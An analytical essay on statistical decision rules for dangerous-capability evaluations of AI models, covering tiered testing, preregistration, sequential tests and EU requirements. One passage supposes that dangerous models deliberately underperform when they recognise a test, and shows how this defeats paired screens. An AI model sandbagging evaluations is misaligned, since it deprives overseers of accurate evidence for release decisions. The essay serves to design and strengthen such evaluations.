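No laboratory uplift trial with 2026 models seems to have been published, although developers may have run their own. The nearest substitute is a new analysis of the 2025 trial by SecureBio and RAND. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a list before doing any laboratory work. The trial had recorded 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle.

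But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original coding implied. The models had often given wrong advice on a problem that requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

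That is plausible, but it is an exploratory finding from one task, and better advice may not lead to more finished experiments. The forecasters expected only slow change. After they learned the 2025 results, their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A repeat of the same size would be unlikely to detect a rise that small. If five of 76 people in the internet group succeeded again, 13 of 77 (17%) in the AI group would have to succeed for the difference to be significant.

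## Tiers of evidence and the action tied to each

The Active Site laboratory trial took eight weeks and 153 participants, and new models came out before it ended. A developer that releases several models a year can't repeat that for each one. But it can run a cheap test on every model and keep the expensive trial for those that the cheap test doesn't settle. A tiered rule fixes this sequence in advance and attaches an action to every point where testing may stop. In the invented hacking case, it might look like this:

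| Tier | Result | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Screen: 500 automated questions, one day | Below last year's model | Release |
| | At or above last year's model | Go on to the 40 tasks |
| Closer examination: the 40 hacking tasks, two weeks | 3 or fewer solved | Release |
| | 4 to 12 solved | Add safeguards for now and go on to the trial |
| | 13 or more solved | Add safeguards, without a trial |
| Trial: beginners attack a simulated company with and without the model, four months | Upper bound of the uplift is below the smallest effect of concern | Remove the added safeguards |
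| | Anything else | Keep them |

### The default in the grey zone

A developer can release the model, add safeguards or gather more evidence. The grey zone exists because of the third option. If the developer could only release the model or add safeguards, the cost rule would give a single cut-off. Gathering more evidence takes four months here, so the rule needs a default for whether the model is available or restricted in the meantime.

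The default action in the grey zone matters as much as the thresholds. If the default is to permit release, the developer will release a dangerous model with a true success rate of 30% whenever it solves 12 tasks or fewer, which happens 58% of the time. A rule with a single cut-off at 13 would give the same result. If the default is to require safeguards, the developer will release that model without them less than 0.1% of the time, but a model with a true rate of 10%, half the threshold, will also get safeguards 58% of the time.

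The default also affects whether anyone resolves the doubt. A developer has a reason to pay for a trial and finish it if its model is under costly restrictions, but little reason if the model is already on sale, because the results can then only hurt the developer.

### Requiring both tests or either one

Suppose 10% of new models are dangerous. A screen flags 95% of the dangerous models (its sensitivity) and passes 60% of the harmless ones (its specificity). A trial has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

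Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous. The screen flags 95 of them, plus 360 of the 900 harmless ones, so a flagged model has a 21% chance of being dangerous (95/455). The trial then flags 76 of the 95 and 36 of the 360. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model with two positive results is dangerous is

(0.10 × 0.95 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.10) = 0.076 / 0.112 ≈ 68%

Requiring both positives is called serial testing, and acting on either is called parallel testing:

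| Developer adds safeguards if | Dangerous models caught (of 100) | Harmless models flagged (of 900) | Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen is positive | 95 | 360 | 21% | 0 |
| Both are positive | 76 | 36 | 68% | 455 |
| Either is positive | 99 | 414 | 19% | 545 |

A serial rule can't catch more dangerous models than the screen alone, because the trial can only clear models that the screen has flagged. Here the trial clears 343 flagged models, 19 of which are dangerous, so a model with a positive screen and a negative trial still has a 5.5% chance of being dangerous.

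If missing a danger is 19 times as bad as applying needless safeguards, the developer should apply safeguards once the chance of danger reaches 5%. At that threshold, a model flagged by the screen should keep its safeguards whatever the trial shows, so running the trial on it wastes money. The trial could change the decision only for models that the screen has cleared, where a positive result raises the chance of danger from 0.9% to 6.9%. But positive results are so rare among these models that the average trial would prevent only about 4% as much harm as needless safeguards cause. If missing a danger is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and the trial determines whether each flagged model keeps its safeguards. Before adding a tier, a developer should therefore check that at least one of its results would change the action.

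All of these figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Suppose instead that 20 of the 100 dangerous models do badly on purpose whenever they recognise a test. Both tests miss those 20 and work as described on the other 80. Requiring two positive results then catches about 61 dangerous models, and acting on either positive result catches 79 instead of 99. The chance that a model with two negative results is dangerous rises from 0.2% to 4%. A developer that measured sensitivity on cooperative reference models wouldn't notice the problem, and a third test with the same weakness wouldn't help.

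The screen and the trial can also share false alarms. If both sets of markers give high scores to confident nonsense, all 90 harmless models that would test positive in the trial may be among the 360 that tested positive in the screen. The chance that a model with two positive results is dangerous then falls from 68% to 46%.

### What the published schemes specify

The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence of three assessments. The first, a relative capability assessment, compares the new model with older ones, mostly on automated benchmarks, and can take only days. The process can stop there if the new model is weaker than one already judged safe without safeguards, or if it is about as capable as one that safeguards have made safe and will get the same safeguards. Otherwise, the developer spends a few days to a couple of weeks on a bottleneck assessment, which tests for skills that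 experts think attackers lack. A model that lacks at least one of these skills may be cleared. If it has them all, the developer adds safeguards as a precaution or runs the third assessment, a threat simulation such as a laboratory trial with novices.

The Forum sets no numerical thresholds and acknowledges that it gives no detailed guidance on when a capability is concerning enough to require safeguards. It reports that many developers may specify in advance how large an improvement triggers fuller testing. It also points out that clearing a model because it lacks one skill has a weakness, since an attacker could get ideas from one model and the practical details from another.

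METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, uses a numerical screen. A model crosses the general capability threshold if it matches or exceeds any one of the listed benchmark scores. This will raise many false alarms, which is acceptable if the next tier is good at clearing harmless models.

According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI runs automated evaluations often and uses expert-led "deep dives" to check that they "are measuring the right things". These checks usefully supplement a strict sequence, in which nobody re-examines a model once it passes the screen.

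OpenAI ties these tests to two tiers of action. A model at the "High" level needs security controls during development and, where misuse is the concern, safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development, and until OpenAI has specified what would be adequate, it is supposed to halt development. OpenAI defines these levels almost entirely in words, such as "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, so the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether the scores amount to a given level. One exception to the verbal definitions is a Critical level for AI self-improvement, which includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

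The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the structure sensible but objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair criticism of a tiered rule, because a required action is vague if the standard for completing it is vague. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described a further set of tiers based on access. A model needs a safety review to move from isolated research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach.

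Google also uses its alert thresholds as a screen. When a model reaches one, Google relies on judgment to estimate how far the model still is from the critical level.

### Screening signals and confirmed uplift

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, assigned numbers to tiers like these for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested an unreleased model with 527 participants who had little expertise in the relevant science. Participants wrote plans for a simulated attack. One group used only internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third wrote a plan with internet search on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

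This design measures two effects. "Generative uplift" is how much better people plan from scratch with the model, and "revisionist uplift" is how much they improve an existing plan with it. The researchers then applied four criteria:

| Criterion | Threshold | Domains above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level instruction | Experts rate at least 10% of the sampled material as expert-level | All four (19% to 69%) |
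| Practical technical instructions | Present for more than 70% of plans | All four (96% to 98%) |
| Reliability | Experts' estimates of success exceed the record of real plots | Radiological; chemical on one of two measures |
| Material uplift | A significant gain of at least 10% of the scale, in both generative and revisionist uplift | Radiological |

The result in each domain depends on material uplift, and the other criteria are auxiliary. If expert-level instruction had been the deciding criterion, the model would have failed in all four domains instead of one, so the criterion would not have distinguished between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is now a baseline capability.

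The requirement for both generative and revisionist uplift is harder to defend, because someone who starts with no plan needs only generative help. In at least one domain, the two effects were significant in opposite directions, and a model that greatly improved new plans while worsening existing ones would not count as providing material uplift. The revisionist comparison is also weak, because participants had both the model and four extra hours on the second day, and no group revised its plans without the model. Gupta and colleagues count the radiological domain as meeting the rule, but in their discussion they stress generative uplift and don't say whether revisionist uplift also met the threshold.

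The reliability thresholds come from historical records. Of 387 known chemical plots, 214 (55%) led to the use of a weapon, compared with 23 of 89 biological plots (26%) and 3 of 42 radiological plots (7%). Experts gave the radiological plans a 23% chance of leading to the use of a weapon, which is above the radiological threshold but below the other two. The threshold is therefore highest for the weapons that past attackers used most often, which may be the opposite of what a safety rule should do.

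Amazon trained the model against the misuse the study had identified and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they retested it. They also recommend mitigation and retesting wherever a model exceeds an auxiliary threshold. By that standard, all four domains would need both, but they give high priority only to the radiological result in their list of follow-up work. A clearer rule would require more testing after an auxiliary signal and safeguards after confirmed uplift.

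### How a gap between tests delays detection

The Amazon criteria also leave a wide space between signals in every domain and uplift in one. A model could become much more dangerous within that space without changing any verdict. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this problem mathematically, using "gap" to mean a range of danger levels that no test covers.

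They place danger on a single scale and let r(u) stand for how sensitive the available tests are at level u. If the danger threshold is y* and a model has reached a higher level y, the chance that every test between the two misses it is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

If the sensitivity is a constant k, this is e^(−k(y − y*)). Take a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. These are the chances that nobody has noticed the crossing by the time models reach 10:

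| Coverage | Sensitivity of 2 | Sensitivity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Even across the scale | under 0.01% | 8% |
| Falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 9% | 41% |

With even coverage, developers who detect the crossing are on average 0.5 units late at the higher sensitivity and about 1.5 units late at the lower one. A complete gap in coverage adds to the delay. If there are no tests between 5 and 7, every model in that range appears to be below the threshold, however many tests there are below 5. If models gain one unit every four months, that gap delays the warning by at least eight months.

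Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate of danger and tests for higher levels. Developers who run only the nearby tests increasingly underestimate the danger as models improve. Those who test only for higher levels don't see the trend towards the threshold and may be unprepared when a model crosses it. The advice is sensible, but the numbers behind it are illustrative. Bova and colleagues looked at two sets of real evaluations and found it difficult to work out how sensitive the tests were.

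### One success against many failures

In this mathematical model, the estimate of danger is the highest level that any test reveals, so one success outweighs any number of failures. This follows from the assumption that tests never raise false alarms. Real tests sometimes do, so how much one success should count depends on the false alarm rate.

Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in a test 30% of the time, while a harmless one appears to succeed 1% of the time because of marking errors or leaked answers. One success multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 30. Each failure multiplies them by 0.70/0.99, so ten independent failures multiply them by 0.031. The failures therefore almost cancel the success, and a starting chance of 10% ends at about 9%. But if testers check the success so thoroughly that a harmless model would pass both the test and the check only once in 10,000 tests,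 the chance of danger rises to 91% despite the ten failures.

A rule can let one success outweigh repeated failures, provided that testers reproduce the success under the stated conditions and an independent expert confirms it. A single significant p-value out of 20 doesn't meet that standard. Failures that share the same software or prompts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures, and failures on other routes to the same harm don't count against the success at all.

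Studies that seem to conflict may simply measure different things. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, puts two biology results side by side. In one study, nonexperts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other is the Active Site trial, which found no significant effect on completing the laboratory work. (Having 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean having 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% succeed without the model, about 54% succeed with it.)

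The results are compatible, because people can write a good protocol and then fail to carry it out, and because the laboratory trial didn't rule out a 2.6-fold increase. Counting one study as evidence of danger and the other as evidence against it would be a mistake. The protocol study is more relevant if the feared attacker is a skilled technician without a plan, and the laboratory trial is more relevant if the attacker is a beginner working alone.

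### When experts may overrule a score

Experts can notice dangers that benchmark scores don't reflect. In the Forum's example, a model has modest scores but gains a new way of helping with laboratory work, so experts may ask for thorough testing anyway. OpenAI relied on both expert assessments and evaluations when it concluded in August that it couldn't rule out critical abilities in Astra.

Letting experts overrule a bad score is riskier than letting them overrule a good one. Bova and colleagues describe how people with a tight deadline may dismiss a first warning as a false alarm and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. A rule can guard against this by requiring experts to show that the test was invalid for a reason listed in advance, and then repeat it, before they move a model to a more lenient tier. They may still move a model to a stricter tier on their judgment alone.

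Experts who can only add caution may add too much, since few people will blame them for a false alarm. The rule can limit this by requiring them to give written reasons, name a result that would change their minds, and set a date on which their decision lapses. Even with these limits, letting experts add caution but not remove it makes sense only if a missed danger does much more harm than needless safeguards.

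Often the measurement is expert judgment. In the Amazon study, two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, and another expert joined them if two scores were at least 3 points apart on an 11-point scale. Adding an expert deals with disagreement but not with mistakes that experts share. The technical experts gave chemical plans an 11% chance of leading to the use of a weapon and an 11% chance of causing mass casualties. In the historical record, only 11 of the 214 chemical attacks (5%) caused 100 or more casualties. The study's scenarios aimed for mass casualties, which explains some of the difference, but it is hard to believe that almost every attack would cause them.

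### Grading evidence by who can check it

Outsiders usually can't check such judgments, or the confidential tests behind them. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, grade safety claims by how far their evidence is open to inspection:

| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the claim may support |
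|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, not a claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

Researchers would list every safety claim in their paper, with its tier, the version of the model they tested and the main uncertainties. Reviewers could reject a tier that hides harmless material. For controlled evidence, Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a pilot with a panel of five to seven people from academia and government AI safety institutes, covering at most five papers per conference.

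The paper considers the objection that AI companies can publish somewhere other than NeurIPS, and replies that companies want the legitimacy of peer review. This reply is only partly convincing, because companies announce most release decisions in system cards, which no conference reviews. But a regulator or a developer's own board could use the same tiers.

How open the evidence is doesn't determine how good it is. A public benchmark that every model passes would qualify for the top tier, while a careful uplift trial with secret materials could end up in the bottom one. The tier should therefore limit how much weight a claim can get, but a high tier shouldn't add weight. In a release decision, that limit should apply only to reassuring evidence. A developer that privately sees its model break into a well-defended network should act on that result, even if no outsider can examine the logs.

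## Registering the rule, retesting and amending it

Preregistration lets outsiders check that a decision rule existed before the results did. Drug researchers have registered their trials for decades. The American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has more than half a million entries. Many psychologists took up the practice as doubts grew about published findings. In 2015, a large project repeated a set of published studies, 97% of which had reported significant results, and only 36% of the repeats did.

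### What to put on file

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for behavioural experiments on AI agents, such as studies of how they negotiate. Its main fields also suit a test for dangerous abilities. The last column fills them in for the invented hacking test:

| Field | What to record | Entry for the 40 hacking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot history | Prompts and models tried so far, and whether early results shaped the plan | 15 prompts and two older models, on practice tasks only |
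| Model version | Exact version, settings and budget | Checkpoint number, sampling settings, 2 million tokens per task |
| Prompts | The full wording, not a summary | Attached |
| Exclusions | What happens to refused or unreadable answers | The rules for refusals, crashes and cheating |
| Primary outcome | The measure that decides | Tasks solved, with one attempt at each |
| Test | The statistical method | Exact one-sided tests against 20%, at 5% in each direction |
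| Decision rule | How to interpret each result | 3 or fewer: rule-out; 13 or more: rule-in; otherwise grey zone |

If an AI model grades the answers, the developer also registers that model's version and instructions. Vaccaro's decision rule covers only how to interpret a result, so a developer has to add what action follows and how to amend the rule.

The pilot history needs adapting for danger tests. Vaccaro worries about a researcher who tries fifteen prompts and registers the one that produced the expected pattern. In a danger test, choosing the prompt that gets the highest score on practice tasks is good elicitation. The risk is that a team stops improving its prompt while the practice scores are still comfortably low, so the record should include the hours spent and the practice scores over time.

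Vaccaro shows how much such choices can change a result, using an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. The experiment covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, five questions and a few other choices. On an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below 0 to above 1. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the models and the questions, but a researcher who reported only three convenient models could still present the finding as robust.

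Researchers following the template also confirm that they haven't started collecting data. Outsiders can't easily check this when a test takes only an afternoon. An independent body could solve the problem by withholding the scored tasks until the developer has registered its rule.

### Declared assumptions

A registered score of 3 out of 40 supports a rule-out only if solving simulated networks has something to do with attacking real ones. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts. For an existing model, they list three:

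- The developer has considered every relevant way the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks can't do the dangerous task.
- The testers brought out enough of the model's ability.

They add seven more for forecasts about future models. One is that models show warning signs early enough for evaluators to catch them before the dangerous ability appears.

Barnett and Thiergart propose stopping development if the evaluations show unacceptable danger or the justifications for the assumptions are inadequate. They also think many of the assumptions can't be justified today, particularly for models that might act on their own. Together, these positions come close to a call for a halt now, regardless of the scores. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still require the list of assumptions and ask developers to name an observation that would refute each one. For example, if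 a cleared model later broke into a real company's network, the assumption about test tasks would be false and the clearance would lapse.

### What would have changed the conclusion

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) approach the same problem from the reader's side in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results in the documents that developers publish with their models. They drafted its 28 criteria with advice from 23 experts. A reviewer gives a report a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion.

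To earn half a point on the falsification criterion, the developer has to describe the results that would have significantly changed its conclusion. To earn the full point, it also has to state whether it registered this interpretation, publicly or with a credible third party. Another criterion covers the score ranges for rule-in and rule-out, and whether the developer set them before or after the test.

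As worded, both criteria reward disclosure rather than registration, so a developer that admits to setting its ranges after the test can apparently get full marks. This fits STREAM's purpose, which is to grade the quality of reporting rather than of the tests, but a high score doesn't prove that the rule was prespecified.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the falsification criterion with a made-up developer that gave its rule to the British and American government institutes before testing. It would move a model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions held:

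- scores above the expert average on two or more benchmarks
- uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices
- red-teamers getting past the safeguards at least 40% of the time
- a major increase in threat in four or more internal scenarios
- a majority of an expert panel in favour of stronger safeguards

This rule is well reported but rather lenient. A model that gave novices 60 points of uplift and outscored the experts would meet only two conditions and stay in the lower tier. An outsider can make that criticism only because the developer wrote the rule down.

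McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them.

### Sealed registration

Publicly registering a bioweapons test could reveal which laboratory steps experts consider hardest. The threshold itself is usually harmless, so a developer can publish it and keep the tasks secret.

For any part of the rule it keeps private, the developer can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. When the developer later shows the file to an auditor, the auditor recomputes the hash and compares it with the published one. The file should contain a long random number, since outsiders might otherwise guess a short rule by trying likely versions until one matches.

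A hash alone doesn't stop a developer from committing to ten rules with different thresholds and later revealing only the one that suits the result. It also can't show that the rule made sense. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a better arrangement, in which government AI safety institutes run a registry with restricted access and independent experts review each plan before data collection. The institute would know how many plans a developer had filed, and the reviewers could catch mistakes such as a threshold that no participant could reach.

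STREAM similarly allows a developer to leave hazardous details out of a report if it gives them to an independent party and prints that party's statement about them.

### Looking at one model several times

Suppose a developer gives a model 40 tasks, calculates a p-value, adds 40 more tasks, and so on up to 200, stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. If the null hypothesis is true, each look has a 5% chance of a false positive, and the five looks together have a chance of about 14%. (The figure isn't 23%, as it would be for five independent tests, because each look includes all the earlier data.)

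A group-sequential design brings the total back to 5% by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter limit at each. Two well-known sets of limits for five equally spaced looks are:

| Look | Tasks so far | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 80 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.016 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 160 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
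| 5 | 200 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's limits allow a clear result to end the test early, but the developer may need a sample up to about 23% larger than for a single test with 80% power. With O'Brien and Fleming's limits, the increase is at most about 3%, but stopping early requires overwhelming evidence.

A developer can use different limits in each direction. O'Brien and Fleming's limits suit a rule-out, since there is rarely a good reason to clear a model on thin early evidence. Pocock's limits suit a rule-in, because a developer should act quickly when it discovers a danger.

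#### A test after every task

The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows a decision after every single task. It compares two specific possibilities. As in the earlier example of the cost rule, let the harmless model solve 10% of tasks and the dangerous one 30%, so that each solved task multiplies the likelihood ratio by 3 and each failure by 7/9. If α is the false alarm rate and β the false clearance rate, the developer declares the capability present when the ratio reaches

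(1 − β)/α

and absent when it falls to

β/(1 − α)

With both rates at 5%, these limits are 19 and 1/19. A run might go like this:

| Task | Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failed | 0.78 |
| 2 | Failed | 0.60 |
| 3 | Solved | 1.81 |
| 4 | Failed | 1.41 |
| 5 | Failed | 1.10 |
| 6 | Solved | 3.29 |
| 7 | Failed | 2.56 |
| 8 | Solved | 7.68 |
| 9 | Solved | 23.05 |

The ratio has passed 19, so the testers stop after nine tasks with a rule-in. Solving the first three tasks would have been enough for that verdict, and failing the first twelve would have cleared the model. By Wald's approximation, the test takes an average of about 17 tasks for the dangerous model and 23 for the harmless one, while a fixed-length test with similar error rates needs about 40.

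The saving depends on the two chosen rates. A model whose true solve rate is 20% matches neither, and gets one verdict or the other largely by luck. Testers have to put the tasks in random order, because a few easy ones at the start could trigger a rule-in. The registration should set a maximum number of tasks, after which a model without a verdict goes into the grey zone.

#### Evidence that survives any stopping rule

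Group-sequential designs and Wald's test require a stopping rule. With an e-value, testers can stop at any point for any reason, or continue because the result looks promising.

An e-value measures the evidence against a null hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the null is true. It works like the winnings of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a game that is fair at best. The chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. In general,

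P(the e-value ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

Let the null be that the invented model solves at least 20% of the tasks. The testers start at 1, multiply by 1.125 for every failure and halve the result for every success. At a true rate of exactly 20%, the average multiplier is

0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1

and at higher rates it is below 1, so the game is never favourable if the null is true. Once the e-value reaches 20, the testers can rule the capability out with a false clearance rate of at most 5%.

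With this freedom, a rule-out can take more tasks. Three solved tasks out of 40 was enough in the fixed test, but here it gives an e-value of 1.125^37 × 0.5^3, or about 9.8, which is below the required 20. Unlike in the fixed test, the testers can then continue, and seven more failures would raise the e-value enough for a rule-out.

An e-value protects only against errors caused by choosing when to stop testing. Testers still have to set the multipliers before they see the results, and they can't drop tasks afterwards.

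In 2024, METR included repeated testing in an example protocol. If a developer needs 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold and the interval includes the threshold, it can rerun all the tasks until the interval is entirely below the threshold, correcting for early stopping. Otherwise, it treats the model as above the threshold. This default is sensible, but METR doesn't specify the correction, and rerunning the same tasks adds less evidence than running new ones.

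### Testing successive versions

Developers test a model at several stages of training. Each version has its own true success rate, so these tests aren't repeated looks at a single quantity, and pooling their results would mix different rates. If the developer releases only the final version, and only after it passes its own test at the 5% level, the developer doesn't need to correct for the earlier tests.

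Retesting becomes a problem when versions hardly differ. Suppose a model exactly at the threshold fails to get a rule-out, and the developer makes a trivial change and tests again with new tasks. After five such attempts, the chance that at least one version gets a rule-out is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. This is higher than the 14% for five looks at one model, because each attempt is independent of the earlier ones.

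A rule can prevent this by defining what counts as a new version. It could require the developer to describe, before the test, a change in training that might plausibly have reduced the capability. Without such a change, the new results are pooled with the old ones and a sequential correction applies. A rule-out for an early version is also weak evidence that a later one lacks the capability, because the later version has had more training and may be more capable.

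Even if each test is honest, the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model grows as a developer tests more versions over the years. As an example of a risk tolerance, METR gives a chance below 1% that a developer causes a catastrophe over its lifetime. It notes that this may require a risk below 0.1% from the next few increases in scale. Before accepting the customary 5% false clearance rate for every model, a developer that adopts such a limit needs to consider how many models it will test and how likely a missed danger is to end in catastrophe.

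### Amending the rule

A developer that refuses to change a bad plan will get bad results. Outsiders can trust an amendment more easily if the people who made it dated it, explained it and hadn't yet seen the results. The 2025 laboratory trial lowered its standard for producing a virus while the analysts still didn't know who was in which group. Gringras published a log of deviations, which let readers judge the changes.

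Researchers can plan some changes in advance. Vaccaro's template allows staged designs, in which researchers register what they will do if a pilot goes badly. If accuracy in the pilot is above 90%, for example, they switch to harder questions from a backup set.

Almost any threshold can look reasonable once the results are known. A developer whose model solved 12 of the 40 hacking tasks (30%) could argue for a threshold of 45% instead of 20%, which would make the result a rule-out. Experts might have accepted the same argument a month earlier, before the results were known. The rule should therefore let a developer tighten a threshold at any time, but apply a looser one only to new data and only after outsiders have agreed to it.

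METR thinks that when a model crosses a threshold in an immature evaluation, developers should often pause and build a better evaluation before taking expensive precautions. But it warns that developers will then have strong reasons, and plenty of opportunity, to design the new evaluation to give the result they want. It recommends scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public.

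### A clause for a broken or saturated benchmark

Benchmarks fail in two common ways. Some tasks turn out to be faulty, or models become so good that nearly all of them pass. For the invented hacking test, an amendment clause could read:

- Before the first scored run, the test leader may change any part of the registration by filing a dated note with reasons. Afterwards, only an outside panel may change it, and the panel doesn't see the model's scores.
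- A task is broken if two professionals can't solve it on the test server, or if its solution was public before the model finished training.
- Broken tasks stay in the count. They count as solved when testers try to rule the capability out, and as unsolved when they try to rule it in. With more than four broken tasks, the test supports neither conclusion and the safeguards for the grey zone apply.
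- The test is saturated if two models in a row solve at least 36 tasks. Both keep their safeguards.
- After saturation, the developer uses 100 harder tasks, which it gave to the panel on the day it registered the rule. The threshold for those tasks, registered on the same day, is 10%, and a rule-out requires 4 or fewer solved.

In the earlier example, one analyst wanted to drop four unsolved tasks because of a broken server, and another wanted to drop three solved tasks because of leaked answers. Under this clause, either discovery leaves the model in the grey zone, so neither analyst gains by looking for only one kind of fault. If both are right, seven tasks are broken and the developer needs a new test.

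The saturation provision lets a harder test replace an easy one, which could help a developer that wants to lift its safeguards. But the developer must have chosen the new threshold before any model saturated the old test.

METR's example protocol offers another way to replace tasks without having to change the threshold. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take people, averages the success rates within each level and adds the averages. Each level has a fixed weight, so adding tasks to a level shouldn't change a model's expected score much, even if it gives the test a larger share of easy or hard tasks.

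### What the EU requires in advance

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that signs commits to writing a framework that includes:

- the points during a model's life at which it will run lighter tests, defined for instance by time, computing power or stage of development
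- tiers for each major risk, which must be measurable, based on capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached
- how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that is adequate
- the safeguards that each tier requires, in broad terms
- estimates of when it will have a model beyond the highest tier reached so far
- who is responsible, how outsiders such as governments can influence the decision, and how it will update the framework

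Developers can use criteria other than tiers for some risks, but not for those that the Code specifies. They must allow a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that fail. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin or the level of acceptable risk. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer can't proceed until it has added safeguards and reassessed the model.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is only partly right that tiers defined beforehand stop developers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. The Code requires a developer to confirm its framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, but doesn't clearly require this before the tests. A developer could see its results, revise a tier and still meet the deadline. It would have to record how and why it changed the framework, with a date and version number,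 so the regulator could see the revision. The tiers are also capability thresholds, and the Code doesn't require developers to register the score on each test that would count as reaching one.

The EU's AI Office can check a good deal because it receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation and a report on each model before release. The report must contain all relevant evaluation results, the elicitation and scoring methods, the safety margin, and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would fail. This last item resembles the falsification criterion in STREAM, but it covers future conditions rather than completed tests.

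The developer also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are too few to find most scoring errors. If 10% of cases are scored wrongly, five samples will include an error only 41% of the time, and it would take 29 to have a 95% chance of including one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but they will help only if it has enough staff to read them. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, includes a statement in which the experts who led the drafting said they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that its existing staff were excellent but few.

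After release, the developer has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. The duty to give access doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. This access lets evaluators find out whether the developer underestimated the model, but they would need the dated documents to check when it wrote its decision rule.

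### Objections to fixing the rule

Vaccaro accepts that registration can force researchers to report an analysis that they later recognise as inferior. The same will happen in safety testing, and the clause for broken tasks would sometimes hold back a harmless model because of five faulty servers. Staged plans and amendments reduce this problem but don't remove it. The result is usually a few weeks of delay, which seems acceptable if the alternative is a rule that developers can set aside whenever it is inconvenient.

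A more serious worry is that developers will train their models to do well on a known test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. An AI developer could remove exactly the knowledge that a registered test covers and leave the model dangerous in ways the test misses. Secret tasks help if someone other than the developer keeps them until training is over. METR suggests scoring models on the non-public part of its task suite. Testers should also try to recover knowledge the developer claims to have removed, because attackers may be able to recover it. These measures help little if the developer trains against the whole category of tasks, so a suspiciously weak result in one narrow area should lead to further tests.

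Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration has any benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make registration more necessary, because researchers can try hundreds of versions and report only one. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because others can rerun the final version but can't see the versions the researchers abandoned.

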